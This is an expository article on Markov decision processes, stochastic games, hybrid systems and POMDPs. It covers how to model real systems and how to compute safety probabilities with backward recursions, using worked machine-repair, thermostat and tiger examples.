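# Markov decision processes and stochastic games for planning and safety analysis under uncertain dynamics

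## What a Markov decision process and a stochastic game are

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of one decision-maker acting on a system that responds partly at random. At each step, the decision-maker observes the system's state and chooses an action, and the system moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. A stochastic game, or Markov game, is the same model with several decision-makers, and the probabilities depend on all their actions. Both are standard tools in operations research, automatic control, robotics, economics and computer science for finding good plans and calculating how likely a system is to stay safe.

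Markov decision processes and stochastic games both use a transition measure, which gives a probability distribution over the next state for each state and action. Many authors call it a transition kernel. Any quantity an analyst computes from such a model, such as an expected profit or a probability of staying safe, depends on this measure, the starting state and how the decision-makers act.

### States, actions and the transition measure

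*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) defines a finite MDP by five items: a finite set of states $\mathcal{S}$; a finite set of actions $\mathcal{A}$; a reward $r(s,a,s')$ for going from state $s$ to state $s'$ under action $a$; a transition measure $P$, where $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that the next state is $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$; and an initial distribution $p_0$, which gives the probability of starting in each state. Because the states and actions are finite, the transition measure is a table with a row for each state-action pair and a column for each next state. Its entries are nonnegative, and each row adds up to 1.

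As an example, a machine can be normal (N), degraded (D) or failed (F). In N it runs, and in D its operator chooses whether to run or repair it. F is an absorbing state, which means that no action leads out of it. Each step earns 1 if the machine runs and 0 if it is under repair or has failed.

| State | Action | Next state N | Next state D | Next state F | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | run | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
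| D | run | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 |
| D | repair | 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0 |
| F | none | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The two middle rows describe the operator's whole problem, which is whether to run or repair a degraded machine. Running it earns an immediate reward but risks failure and never returns the machine to N. Repairing it earns no reward and also carries a small risk, but it usually helps.

The word "Markov" in the name refers to an assumption that the table makes silently. The next state depends on the past only through the present state and action:

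$$\Pr(s_{t+1}=s' \mid s_0,a_0,\dots,s_t,a_t)=P(s' \mid s_t,a_t).$$

This is the Markov property. In the example, a machine that runs in D has a 0.2 chance of failing at the next step, regardless of how long it has been in D or how many times it has been repaired. For a real machine, that could easily be false. But whether the property holds depends as much on what the modeller includes in the state as on the physical system. The lecture notes *Markov Decision Problems* describe a state as a summary that is sufficient for predicting the future without further information about the past. In mechanics, for example, positions and momenta together form such a summary, but positions alone do not. In *A Markovian Decision Process*, Bellman (1957) considered a machine whose chance of breaking down rises or falls with its age. His state records, for each possible source of trouble, how many items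 the machine has produced since someone last examined that source. Including these ages in the state restores the Markov property but requires many more states.

The machine's table is also the same at every step. If the transition measure changes with time, we can put the model in the standard form by including the step number in the state.

Tables stop working when states fill a continuum, as temperatures and positions do. A table would need infinitely many columns, and the probability of hitting any one exact value is typically zero. So the transition measure assigns probabilities to sets of next states instead: $P(B \mid s,a)$ is the probability that the next state lies in the set $B$. If the state of the machine were its wear in millimetres, the measure would give the probability that the wear after the next step lies between 2 and 3 millimetres, and likewise for any other interval.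 Two conditions apply. For a fixed state and action, $P(\cdot \mid s,a)$ must be a probability measure: it is never negative, it gives 1 to the set of all states, and it adds up over disjoint sets. For a fixed set $B$, the number $P(B \mid s,a)$ must depend on $s$ and $a$ in a measurable way, a technical condition which makes sure that averages over states exist. Where the next state has a density $k$, the measure takes the familiar form

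$$P(B \mid s,a)=\int_B k(s' \mid s,a)\,ds'.$$

Otherwise, the main change to the formulas is that sums over next states become integrals. The finite table is the special case in which $P(B \mid s,a)$ is the sum of the entries for the states in $B$ in the row for $(s,a)$.

### Policies

A policy, usually written $\pi$, is a rule that picks an action, possibly at random, based on what the decision-maker has observed so far. At step $t$, the decision-maker has observed the history $h_t=(s_0,a_0,s_1,a_1,\dots,s_t)$. Policies differ in how much of this history they use.

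A history-dependent policy may use the whole history, as in "repair a degraded machine, unless the last repair left it degraded". A Markov policy uses only the current state and the step number, as in "repair in D during the first fifty steps, and run after that". A stationary policy uses only the current state, as in "always repair in D" or "in D, toss a coin between running and repairing". "Always repair in D" is also deterministic, since it involves no chance. Every stationary policy is a Markov policy, and every Markov policy is a history-dependent policy.

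The Markov property, which is easy to confuse with Markov policies, belongs to the system and holds under any policy. But under a history-dependent policy, the sequence of states without the actions may not form a Markov chain (a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one). Under a stationary policy, the state sequence is always a Markov chain, which is part of why analysts like such policies.

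There are also practical reasons. Grand-Clément points out that a history-dependent policy may require a record of everything that has happened, and that a random choice can be hard to defend to the people who must carry it out, for example when the states are patients' conditions and the actions are treatments.

### One distribution over whole trajectories

A trajectory is the full record of a run, $(s_0,a_0,s_1,a_1,\dots)$, continued without end. A policy and a transition measure, together with a starting distribution, settle how likely every possible trajectory is. The construction goes forward one draw at a time, and Neyman, in *From Markov Chains to Stochastic Games*, sets it out as three rules: draw the first state from the initial distribution, draw each action from the policy given the history so far, and draw each next state from the transition measure given the current state and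 action. For the first $n$ steps the probabilities simply multiply:

$$\Pr(s_0,a_0,\dots,s_n)=p_0(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{n-1}\pi(a_t \mid h_t)\,P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t,a_t).$$

The decision-maker controls the factors $\pi$ in this product and has no hold on the factors $P$.

The formula covers only finite stretches, but some statements, such as "the machine never fails", concern infinitely many steps. Their probability cannot be found by adding up the probabilities of single infinite trajectories, since each of these usually has probability zero. However, the finite distributions agree with one another, in that summing the distribution for $n+1$ steps over everything that can happen in the last step gives the distribution for $n$ steps. By the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem, exactly one probability distribution over infinite trajectories then matches all the finite ones. Renault (2019), in *A tutorial on Zero-sum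 Stochastic Games*, compares this to tossing a coin at every stage, which likewise induces a distribution over endless sequences of heads and tails.

The theorem also covers continuous states, provided that the policy meets a measurability condition like the one on the transition measure. It guarantees that the probability that the machine never fails has a single value once the policy, the transition measure and the start are fixed. If two analysts agree on those three things but report different numbers, at least one of them has made a mistake, or they have answered different questions.

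The construction allows random choices at every step. A decision-maker could also randomise just once, by drawing a complete deterministic policy at the outset and following it to the end. Neyman shows that the two ways of randomising produce exactly the same distributions over trajectories. From this he concludes that a single decision-maker loses nothing by giving up randomness when the aim is to maximise the expectation of some bounded quantity that depends on the trajectory. The probability of staying safe is such an expectation: count 1 for a trajectory that stays in the permitted states and 0 for any other. (Deterministic policies may still have to depend on the history here.)

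### Value functions and the Bellman equation

To compare policies one needs a score. The most common one is the expected discounted reward, where a discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and less than 1, makes a reward count for less the later it comes. The value function of a policy gives this score for each starting state:

$$v^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{s}\bigl[R_0+\gamma R_1+\gamma^2 R_2+\cdots\bigr].$$

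Here $R_t$ is the reward earned at step $t$, and the expectation is over the trajectory distribution just described, starting from state $s$. When the goal is to meet a requirement such as "do not fail", the value function gives the probability of meeting it from each state.

For a stationary policy in a finite MDP, computing $v^{\pi}$ means solving a system of linear equations, one per state. Finding the best policy by trying each one is impossible, because a policy can depend on the whole history and there are infinitely many of them. Bellman (1954), in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, thought that enumerating sequences of decisions requires too much information, and that it is "virtually impossible" when outcomes are random. A decision-maker needs only a rule for what to do now, given the current state. His principle of optimality supplies this rule by requiring that, whatever the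 first decision was, the remaining decisions be optimal for the state that resulted from it.

For discounted reward, the principle becomes the Bellman equation, which the best attainable value function $v$ satisfies at every state:

$$v(s)=\max_{a}\sum_{s'}P(s' \mid s,a)\,\bigl[r(s,a,s')+\gamma\,v(s')\bigr].$$

On the right-hand side, the decision-maker takes action $a$, collects one reward and lands in $s'$, and $v(s')$ is the value of everything from there on. Because the unknown $v$ appears on both sides, the right-hand side can be read as an operator that turns one guess at the value function into another. Averaging over next states and maximising over actions can't widen the largest gap between two guesses, and the factor $\gamma$ shrinks it, so the operator is a contraction. The equation therefore has exactly one solution, and applying the operator repeatedly converges to it from any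 first guess.

The solution also yields a policy, which picks an action that attains the maximum in each state. This policy is stationary and deterministic, and in a finite discounted MDP no policy of any kind does better from any starting state. Neyman credits the theorem to David Blackwell. Grand-Clément gives a short argument for why memory doesn't help. Suppose a history-dependent policy acts for one step and then receives a final reward equal to $v$ of the state it reaches, discounted by $\gamma$. Because the Bellman equation takes the maximum over all actions, the total cannot exceed $v$ of the starting state. Repeating the argument gives the same bound for any number of steps. As the number of steps grows, discounting drives the final reward to zero, so the policy's own value cannot exceed $v$ of the starting state either.

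For the machine, the theorem cuts the search down to two candidates: always run in D, or always repair in D.

When reward counts over a fixed number of steps, called the horizon, the best action can depend on how many steps are left. Renault gives a one-player example in which the best plan is to alternate between two states for most of the game and move to a third state three or four stages before the end. No single policy in this example is optimal for every long horizon. With finitely many states and actions, it is enough to use a Markov policy, which can choose actions based on both the current state and the step number. For continuous states, according to Sorin in *Classification and Basic Tools*, the natural approach is to look for enough regularity in how the problem varies with the state to produce policies that come within any chosen margin of the optimum.

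### Several players

A stochastic game has states, as a Markov decision process does, but replaces the single action with a joint action $a=(a^1,\dots,a^n)$, which combines one action from each player. In Sorin's description, every player sees the current state and chooses an action, and all players then learn the joint action. The joint action determines a reward for each player, $r^i(s,a)$, and the distribution of the next state, $P(\cdot \mid s,a)$. A player's policy is called a strategy, and strategies fall into the same classes as policies. One strategy per player, together with a starting state, again determines a single distribution over trajectories.

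Renault gives a small game in which each player has two actions. If both choose their first action, player 1 receives 0 and the game stays in the same state. If exactly one chooses the second action, the game moves permanently to a state where player 1 receives 1 at every later stage. If both choose the second action, it moves permanently to a state where player 1 receives 0 at every later stage. Player 2's reward is always the negative of player 1's. Neither player alone can force the game into a particular final state, so neither can calculate the chance of reaching it without assuming something about how the other will play.

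"The best policy" has a clear meaning in an MDP, but in a stochastic game the value of a strategy depends on the other players' strategies. An analyst therefore has to decide what to assume about the other players, for example that their aims are exactly opposed to the first player's, or that they pursue aims of their own.

A stochastic game with one player is an MDP, and one with a single state is a repeated game, in which the players face the same choices and rewards in every round. Neyman notes that if all players but one use fixed stationary strategies, the remaining player faces an MDP whose transition measure incorporates the others' behaviour. This reduction is useful in practice. If every player uses a stationary strategy, the game reduces to a Markov chain.

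### Origins

Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*, defined the stochastic game for two players with opposed aims, before the one-player model was called a Markov decision process. Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, call it the first general dynamic model of a game, and note that Shapley also proved that it has an equilibrium in stationary strategies. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Stochastic game*, play in his version has some chance of ending at every step, whatever the players do, which keeps the expected total reward finite. Discounting has the same effect, because if play ends with probability $1-\gamma$ after each step, the expected total reward equals the expected discounted reward of a game that never ends. The later paper *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games* dropped the assumption that play can end at every step and offered an algorithm for play that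 goes on forever.

In the same years, Richard Bellman was developing dynamic programming, his method of solving multi-stage decision problems through equations like the one above. He presented it to the American Mathematical Society in September 1953, and the printed address cites a recent paper by Shapley. The name "Markov decision process" came with Bellman's paper of April 1957, written at the RAND Corporation. The paper grew out of an equipment replacement problem in which a machine produces items, some of them defective, and occasionally breaks down. The machine's owner must decide when to inspect it, repair it or replace its parts.

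## Writing a real system down as a model

To write down his replacement problem, Bellman had to decide what to record about the machine, how often to observe it and what actions its owner could take. Anyone who models a real system has to make the same three choices, and a mistake in any of them affects every later calculation, even an exact one.

### State, time step, actions and failure

Amin, Abate and colleagues (2006), in *Reachability Analysis for Controlled Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, model a room with a thermostat and one heater. Their state consists of whether the heater is on or off and the average temperature of the room. This is enough if nothing else about the past helps predict the next temperature. It might not be enough in a building with thick walls, because a room at 70°F cools more slowly when its walls are warm. The modeller would then have to add the wall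 temperature to the state.

The room-temperature model uses a time step of one minute, which determines when the decision-maker can act and when safety is checked. If the room overheats and cools down again between checks, the model counts it as safe. Shorter steps catch more of these excursions, but they need a new transition measure, and scaling the old probabilities in proportion to the step length gives the wrong one. In the machine example, a degraded machine that keeps running fails with probability 0.2 per step. If steps are half as long, the probability is $1-\sqrt{0.8}\approx 0.106$ rather than 0.1, since the chances of surviving two half-steps must multiply to 0.8. Shorter steps also change the decision problem by giving the operator more chances to intervene. They can break the Markov property too, because a ten-minute draught is a passing disturbance in an hourly model but makes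 the disturbances in successive steps of a one-minute model dependent.

The actions should be what the decision-maker can actually do. In the thermostat model, the action is a command to switch, which takes effect within a given minute with probability 0.8. A simpler model might let the controller choose "heater on" directly, but that would leave out the delay, which Amin and colleagues say partly explains why some of their simulated runs leave the desired range.

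The model's state must contain enough information to determine whether the system has failed. The current temperature is enough if failure means being outside the range from 70 to 80°F, but if failure means staying above 80°F for three minutes in a row, the state must also include a count of those minutes. Lavaei, Soudjani and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, describe a general way to track such history using a finite automaton, which follows the trajectory step by step and moves among a finite number of positions according to what has happened so far. Adding the automaton's position to the state turns a requirement about the history into a requirement about the state.

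When the question is whether a system ever fails, the failure state should be absorbing, even if mechanics would restart the real system. Otherwise, a machine that fails at step 3 and runs again at step 4 looks the same at step 10 as one that never failed.

### From an equation to a transition measure

Engineers often start from an equation that gives the next state in terms of the current state, the action and a random disturbance:

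$$s_{t+1}=f(s_t,a_t,w_t).$$

To turn this into a transition measure, fix the state and the action and ask how likely the noise $w_t$ is to carry the next state into a set $B$:

$$P(B \mid s,a)=\Pr\bigl(f(s,a,w_t)\in B\bigr).$$

In the thermostat model with the heater on, the temperature follows

$$x_{t+1}=x_t-0.1\,(x_t-10.5)+10+w_t.$$

Each minute, the room cools by a tenth of the difference between its temperature and the outside temperature of 10.5°F, and the heater warms it by 10°F. The noise is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For a room at 75°F, the next temperature is normal with mean 78.55 and standard deviation 1, and it exceeds 80°F with probability about 0.07.

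The conversion relies on the noise being independent from step to step. Outdoor weather isn't independent, since one cold minute usually follows another. In that case the modeller can put the latest disturbance into the state and treat only its change as noise.

A transition measure can also be turned into an equation, and Lavaei and colleagues note that the two descriptions are equivalent. For example, the next state of a degraded machine under repair can be determined by a number $u$ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The next state is normal if $u<0.6$, degraded if $0.6\le u<0.95$, and failed otherwise. This equation gives the same probabilities as the row of the table.

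### Joining modes, continuous motion and resets

The thermostat combines a switch with a temperature that varies continuously. Such a model is a discrete-time stochastic hybrid system, which Abate, Prandini and colleagues (2008), in *Probabilistic Reachability and Safety for Controlled Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, define as follows. The state is a pair $s=(q,x)$, where $q$ is a mode from a finite list and $x$ is a vector of real numbers whose length may depend on the mode. The action is also a pair, $(u,\sigma)$. Three distributions describe a step:

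- $T_q(q' \mid s,u)$ is the probability that the next mode is $q'$.
- $T_x(B \mid s,u)$ is the probability that the next $x$ lies in $B$ if the mode stays the same.
- $R(B \mid s,\sigma,q')$ is the probability that the next $x$ lies in $B$ if the mode changes to $q'$. This is the reset.

To simulate a step, draw the next mode from $T_q$, and then draw the next $x$ from $T_x$ or $R$, depending on whether the mode has changed. Multiplying the probabilities of the two draws gives one transition measure for the whole system:

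$$T_s(\{q'\}\times B \mid s,(u,\sigma))=\begin{cases}T_q(q' \mid s,u)\,T_x(B \mid s,u) & \text{if } q'=q,\\ T_q(q' \mid s,u)\,R(B \mid s,\sigma,q') & \text{if } q'\neq q.\end{cases}$$

A hybrid system is therefore an MDP with states $(q,x)$, actions $(u,\sigma)$ and transition measure $T_s$. It needs no separate theory, though mixing discrete and continuous parts makes the computations harder.

$T_q$ can represent switches that may happen and switches that must happen. A component that can break at any moment has a positive probability of changing mode from every state. A relief valve that always opens above a certain pressure has zero probability of staying in the closed mode above that pressure, whatever the action.

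Replacing a worn part is an obvious example of a reset, since it brings the wear back to nearly zero. In the thermostat model, the temperature doesn't jump when the heater switches, but the reset still determines which mode governs the minute of the switch. Amin and colleagues use the old mode. If the heater is off, the room is at 70°F and the controller sends the command to switch on, the expected temperature a minute later is about 64°F, whether or not the switch succeeds. *Reachability for Partially Observable Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2014) uses a slightly different definition, in which the mode updates first and the new mode governs the continuous motion. The expected temperature would then be about 74°F if the switch succeeds. Copying the thermostat's numbers into this second definition would therefore make the modeled room much safer.

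### Chance, agents and fixed unknowns

The modeller also has to decide how to represent each uncertain quantity. Reliability engineers commonly distinguish aleatory uncertainty, or chance, from epistemic uncertainty, or lack of knowledge. In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or better models, and aleatory otherwise. For models of decisions over time, it helps to also ask how the quantity would behave if the same situation recurred, and whether it would change in response to the policy.

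If a quantity would be drawn afresh each time the same state and action recurred, with steady frequencies that depend neither on its earlier values nor on the policy, it is repeatable chance and belongs in the transition measure. Treating it as an opponent makes the model far too pessimistic. In the example machine, an opponent who could pick any outcome that has positive probability would cause a failure in two steps, from normal to degraded and from degraded to failed, whatever the operator did. Lesser makes the same criticism, in *Stochastic Reachability for Safety Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, of methods that put bounds on random disturbances and then plan for the worst case. Normally distributed noise is unbounded, so it has no worst case to plan for.

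If a probability in the model would change once somebody learned of the policy, it depends on a purposeful agent, who should be modelled as a player. Suppose thieves break into a guarded warehouse on one night in a hundred. A model that fixes the nightly break-in probability at 0.01, whatever the guard does, implies that the owner can dismiss the guard at no extra risk. But the 0.01 describes only how thieves behave when there is a guard. Modelling the thieves as a player avoids this mistake, but the modeller then has to specify what they want and what they can observe before they act.

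Modellers sometimes knowingly include a person's behaviour in the transition measure. Lesser describes a model of automated anaesthesia in which a pump delivers a drug continuously and an anaesthetist may add single doses. The model represents the anaesthetist's actions as a Markov chain, which Lesser calls an oversimplified picture of human decisions. A real anaesthetist would presumably give more doses if a new pump policy delivered less of the drug, so a chain fitted under the old policy could be wrong under the new one.

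A quantity that keeps a single value throughout the run, such as the quality of a particular batch of parts, is a fixed unknown. If the modeller can give probabilities for its possible values, the modeller treats it as a hidden part of the state. If the modeller can only say which values are possible, the modeller represents it with an uncertainty set, which is a set of candidate transition measures.

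Modelling a fixed unknown as something that changes at every step can remove the reason to learn. In a small example by Grand-Clément, a decision-maker repeatedly chooses between two actions, only one of which leads to a reward, without knowing which. If the rewarding action never changes, the first try can reveal it, and every later choice can be right. If an adversary can swap the two actions before each choice, past results don't help, and the best policy is to toss a coin every time. Modelling the fixed unknown as such an adversary therefore halves the reward the decision-maker can expect from the second choice on.

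One quantity may have to appear in two parts of the model. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* that chance and lack of knowledge often occur together in engineering problems. Their example is the wind load on a building. The wind is random, but engineers estimate its long-term statistics from past data, and more data would improve the estimate. In an MDP, the individual gusts would go into the transition measure, and the unknown strength of the local wind climate would be a hidden state or part of an uncertainty set.

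### A state that leaves something out

A numerical example shows the damage from treating a fixed unknown as chance. Suppose that half of the units from a supplier are sound and fail with probability 0.01 per step, while the other half are weak and fail with probability 0.19. The two kinds look the same. A modeller who doesn't know about them measures a failure rate of 0.10 in new units and puts it in the table.

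The model is right about the first step. For ten steps it gives a survival probability of $0.9^{10}=0.349$, but the true figure is

$$\tfrac12\,(0.99^{10}+0.81^{10})=0.513.$$

The model is too pessimistic here because it repeatedly applies the average risk to every unit. In reality, the weak units mostly fail early, leaving sound ones that mostly survive.

Now suppose a system runs two units from the same batch, one as a backup, and both are of the same kind. In the model their failures are independent, so the chance that both fail in the first step is $0.10^2=0.010$. But if one unit is weak then so is the other, so the true chance is $\tfrac12(0.01^2+0.19^2)=0.0181$, almost twice as high, and this time the model makes the system look safer than it is.

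The error can change direction with the horizon. Over ten steps, the model overestimates the probability that both units have failed by the end, giving 0.424 when the true value is 0.390. An analyst who suspects an omitted variable therefore can't correct for it by adding a margin on one side.

The omission also leads to bad decisions. A unit that has survived ten steps is probably sound, and its chance of failing in the next step is 0.031, but in the model it is still 0.10, the same as for a new unit. An owner who relied on the model would see no harm in replacing old units as a precaution, even though each replacement would roughly triple the risk of failure in the next step.

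The opposite mistake is to assume two hidden kinds of unit when every unit fails with probability 0.10 per step. The model would then give a ten-step survival probability of 0.513 instead of the true 0.349, and it would wrongly treat each step survived as evidence of the unit's quality.

### Adding memory to the state

One repair is to add the relevant part of the history to the state. For a single unit, the number of steps it has survived is enough. A working unit then fails with probability 0.100 in its first step, 0.091 in its second and 0.031 in its eleventh, and a table with these numbers gives the correct ten-step survival probability. Bellman's count of the items produced since the last inspection works the same way.

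When there is no obvious counter, the modeller can include the last $k$ observations and the actions between them in the state. If the next observation depends on nothing earlier, the system is a $k$-th order MDP, the enlarged state has the Markov property, and all the standard methods apply. Shi (2025) explains in *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning* that too small a $k$ can produce a worse policy, while too large a $k$ adds irrelevant variables and makes the policy unreliable when data are limited. The number of states also grows exponentially with $k$. With ten possible observations and four possible actions, $k=4$ requires $10^4\times 4^3=640{,}000$ states.

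### Beliefs over hidden states

For some systems, no fixed length of memory is enough. Shi uses a standard example in which a tiger sits behind one of two doors. At each step, the decision-maker can open a door or listen, and listening identifies the tiger's door correctly 85 per cent of the time. The reward is -1 for listening, -100 for opening the tiger's door and 10 for opening the other. Every sound heard so far gives information about where the tiger is, so a policy that remembers only the last few sounds loses some of that information.

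A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) handles such cases. It adds to an MDP a set of observations and a rule $O(o \mid s',a)$, which gives the probability of observing $o$ when action $a$ has led to the hidden state $s'$. The decision-maker keeps a belief $b$, a probability distribution over the hidden states, and updates it by Bayes' rule after each action and observation:

$$b'(s')=\frac{O(o \mid s',a)\sum_{s}P(s' \mid s,a)\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid b,a)}.$$

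The sum applies the transition measure to the old belief, and the factor $O$ then gives more weight to states that make the observation likely. The denominator is the numerator summed over all $s'$, so the new belief adds up to 1.

In the tiger example, the belief starts at one half for each door. After one sound from the left, the probability that the tiger is on the left is 0.85. Opening the right-hand door would then give an expected reward of $0.85\times 10-0.15\times 100=-6.5$, so it is too early to open it. A second sound from the left raises the probability to 0.97 and the expected reward to 6.7. If the second sound comes from the right instead, the belief returns to one half.

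The belief contains everything in the history that helps to predict the future. The next belief depends on the past only through the current belief, the action and the new observation, and the current belief and the action determine how likely each observation is. A POMDP is therefore an MDP whose states are beliefs. (If the modeller also doubts the probabilities that enter the update, the problem becomes a robust POMDP, which combines hidden states with an uncertainty set.)

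For safety, the decision-maker must also track whether the system has already failed unnoticed. Lesser replaces the belief with a weight for each state, equal to the probability, given the observations, that the system is in that state now and was in the safe set at every earlier step. In a finite model, adding an absorbing failure state has the same effect, because the belief then includes the probability that the system has already failed.

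Updating a belief over $n$ hidden states takes about $n^2$ multiplications, but planning takes far more computation because even two hidden states give infinitely many possible beliefs. The number of plans that say what to do after each sequence of observations also grows quickly. With three actions and two possible observations, there are $3^{15}$ plans for four steps, about 14 million, and $3^{31}$ for five, about 600 trillion. Exact algorithms discard most of these plans, but the number that remains can still be too large. Approximate methods such as point-based value iteration compute values only at selected beliefs. Lesser tried a modified version on a temperature problem with one continuous variable, and described safety with noisy observations as "much more expensive" than safety with full information. Choosing actions from the latest observation alone doesn't avoid the difficulty,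 since Grand-Clément notes that finding good stationary policies for POMDPs is also computationally hard.

### How an omission shows in data

An analyst can test for the Markov property by checking whether the history improves predictions made from the current state and action. In the example with two kinds of units, this means comparing failure rates at different ages. Out of 1,000 new units, about 900 survive the first step. In the second step, about 82 of them fail, where the model predicts 90, and chance could easily produce this difference. In the eleventh step, about 16 of the 513 survivors fail, where the model predicts 51, and chance is no longer a plausible explanation. A short study would therefore have missed the omission.

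Comparing rates is harder when there are several continuous observations. Shi, Wan and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data*, train one algorithm to predict the next observation from the current observation and action, and another to predict the previous step from the current one. Their test checks whether the forward and backward prediction errors are unrelated, as they should be if the Markov property holds. To choose the length of memory, they run the test with $k=1,2,3,\ldots$ and stop at the first $k$ that it doesn't reject. If it rejects every length up to a chosen limit, they conclude that the system is a POMDP.

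One study used hourly records of six people with type 1 diabetes over eight weeks to test how many hours of memory a model needs. The observations were blood glucose, food intake and exercise, and the action was the insulin dose. The test rejected memories of one, two and three hours but not four. Policies trained on some of the patients and evaluated on the others had an estimated return of −90.8 with one hour of memory and −52.6 with four, where values nearer zero mean better glucose control. Every memory longer than one hour did much better than one hour, which is strong evidence for using more than one. The evidence for exactly four is weaker, because eight hours gave −54.9 and three hours gave −63.8, which is worse than two. With only six patients, the smaller differences may well be noise.

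Failing to reject the Markov property is weaker evidence than rejecting it. In Shi and colleagues' simulations of the tiger problem, where listening was right only 70 per cent of the time, their test rejected the property well over half the time in almost all settings at a significance level of 0.1, but did worse with less data and longer memories. Mysore (2026), in *Prediction-Based Markov Violation Scores for Detecting Non-Markovian Observations in Reinforcement Learning*, evaluated a simpler score on simulated control tasks. He added noise that persisted from step to step, removed whatever the current observation could predict, and checked whether older observations could predict the rest. The score detected the violation in only 7 of 16 combinations of task and learning algorithm, although the violations lowered reward in 13 of 16 conditions.

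Such a test cannot detect a variable that never changed during data collection. For example, if all the records of a machine come from one winter, its temperature might affect every transition, but including the history would not improve the predictions until the records covered summer too.

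## Computing the probability of staying safe

A finished model lets an analyst calculate how likely the system is to stay safe. The analyst first has to fix a safe set $A$, which contains the states the system must not leave, and a horizon of $n$ steps. For a policy $\pi$ and a starting state $s$, the safety probability is

$$p^{\pi}_{s}(A)=\Pr\nolimits^{\pi}_{s}\bigl(s_k\in A \text{ for all } k=0,1,\dots,n\bigr).$$

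Adding up the probabilities of all safe trajectories is impractical for long horizons. Even the small machine, which has two working states, has up to $2^{60}$ (about $10^{18}$) sequences of states that avoid failure for sixty steps. Amin and colleagues showed in their thermostat paper that dynamic programming avoids this enumeration, and Abate and colleagues developed the method in full two years later.

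### The backward recursion

Let $1_A(s)$ be 1 if the state $s$ is in $A$ and 0 otherwise. The product $1_A(s_0)\,1_A(s_1)\cdots 1_A(s_n)$ is then 1 for a trajectory that stays in $A$ throughout and 0 for any other, so its expectation is the safety probability:

$$p^{\pi}_{s}(A)=\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{s}\Bigl[\prod_{k=0}^{n}1_A(s_k)\Bigr].$$

A single unsafe step contributes a zero, which makes the whole product zero. A sum would instead count the safe steps, so a system that left the safe set once in sixty steps would still score 60 out of 61.

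Now let $V^{\pi}_k(s)$ be the probability that a system in state $s$ at step $k$ stays in $A$ from then until step $n$. At the last step only the current state matters, so $V^{\pi}_n(s)=1_A(s)$. At any earlier step, the system must be in $A$ now and stay in $A$ from the next state on. By the Markov property, the chance of the latter depends only on what the next state is. For a Markov policy that takes action $\pi_k(s)$ at step $k$, this gives

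$$V^{\pi}_k(s)=1_A(s)\sum_{s'}P(s' \mid s,\pi_k(s))\,V^{\pi}_{k+1}(s').$$

To find the best policy, replace the policy's action by the action with the highest expected value:

$$V_n(s)=1_A(s),\qquad V_k(s)=1_A(s)\,\max_{a}\sum_{s'}P(s' \mid s,a)\,V_{k+1}(s').$$

After $n$ rounds, $V_0(s)$ is the highest safety probability that any policy can achieve from $s$, and the maximising actions form a policy that achieves it. Maximising at each step separately is optimal because the weights $P(s' \mid s,a)$ are never negative, so raising the probability of staying safe from a next state cannot lower it from the current state.

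For the machine, the safe set is {N, D}. With one step to go, a normal machine cannot fail, and a degraded machine survives with probability 0.8 if it runs and $0.6+0.35=0.95$ if the operator repairs it. With two steps to go, the probability of staying safe is $0.9\times 1+0.1\times 0.95=0.995$ from N, and repairing in D gives $0.6\times 1+0.35\times 0.95=0.9325$. One more round completes the table. The last column gives the probability of staying safe when the operator runs the machine now and acts as safely as possible afterwards.

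| Steps to go | From N | From D, repair now | From D, run now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.995 | 0.9325 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.98875 | 0.923375 | 0.746 |

Repair is the safer action in D at every step. If the operator always repairs the machine in D, a machine that starts in N survives three steps with probability 0.98875. If the operator never repairs it, the probability is 0.946 from N and 0.512 from D.

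### The probability of leaving the safe set

The same calculation can be run on failures. Let $\bar A$ be the set of all states outside $A$. The largest of the indicators $1_{\bar A}(s_0),\dots,1_{\bar A}(s_n)$ is 1 if the trajectory ever leaves the safe set and 0 otherwise, and the lowest achievable probability of leaving follows from

$$W_n(s)=1_{\bar A}(s),\qquad W_k(s)=1_{\bar A}(s)+1_A(s)\,\min_{a}\sum_{s'}P(s' \mid s,a)\,W_{k+1}(s').$$

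For the machine over three steps, this gives 0.01125 from N and 0.076625 from D, which are 1 minus the figures in the table. Abate and colleagues prove by induction that $V_k+W_k=1$ at every step. The equality holds at step $n$. If it holds at step $k+1$, then for each action the average of $W_{k+1}$ is 1 minus the average of $V_{k+1}$, because the transition probabilities add up to 1. The action that minimises one average therefore maximises the other, so the equality also holds at step $k$.

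The two recursions give the same policy, but the recursion for $W$ is better for computing very small risks. Double-precision numbers just below 1 are about $10^{-16}$ apart, so if the failure probability is $10^{-18}$, a computer stores the safety probability as exactly 1. The recursion for $W$ stores the failure probability itself and keeps the small number.

### Sets of safe starts

Engineers often want to know from which states a system is safe enough. Amin and colleagues, and after them Abate and colleagues, fix a tolerated risk $\varepsilon$ and define the probabilistic safe set of a policy as all starts from which the safety probability is at least $1-\varepsilon$:

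$$S^{\pi}(\varepsilon)=\{s: p^{\pi}_{s}(A)\ge 1-\varepsilon\},\qquad S^{*}(\varepsilon)=\{s: \sup_{\pi}p^{\pi}_{s}(A)\ge 1-\varepsilon\}.$$

The second set, the maximal probabilistic safe set, uses the best policy for each initial state, so it contains the first. Once the recursion has produced $V_0$, we can find $S^{*}(\varepsilon)$ for any $\varepsilon$ by checking where $V_0$ is at least $1-\varepsilon$.

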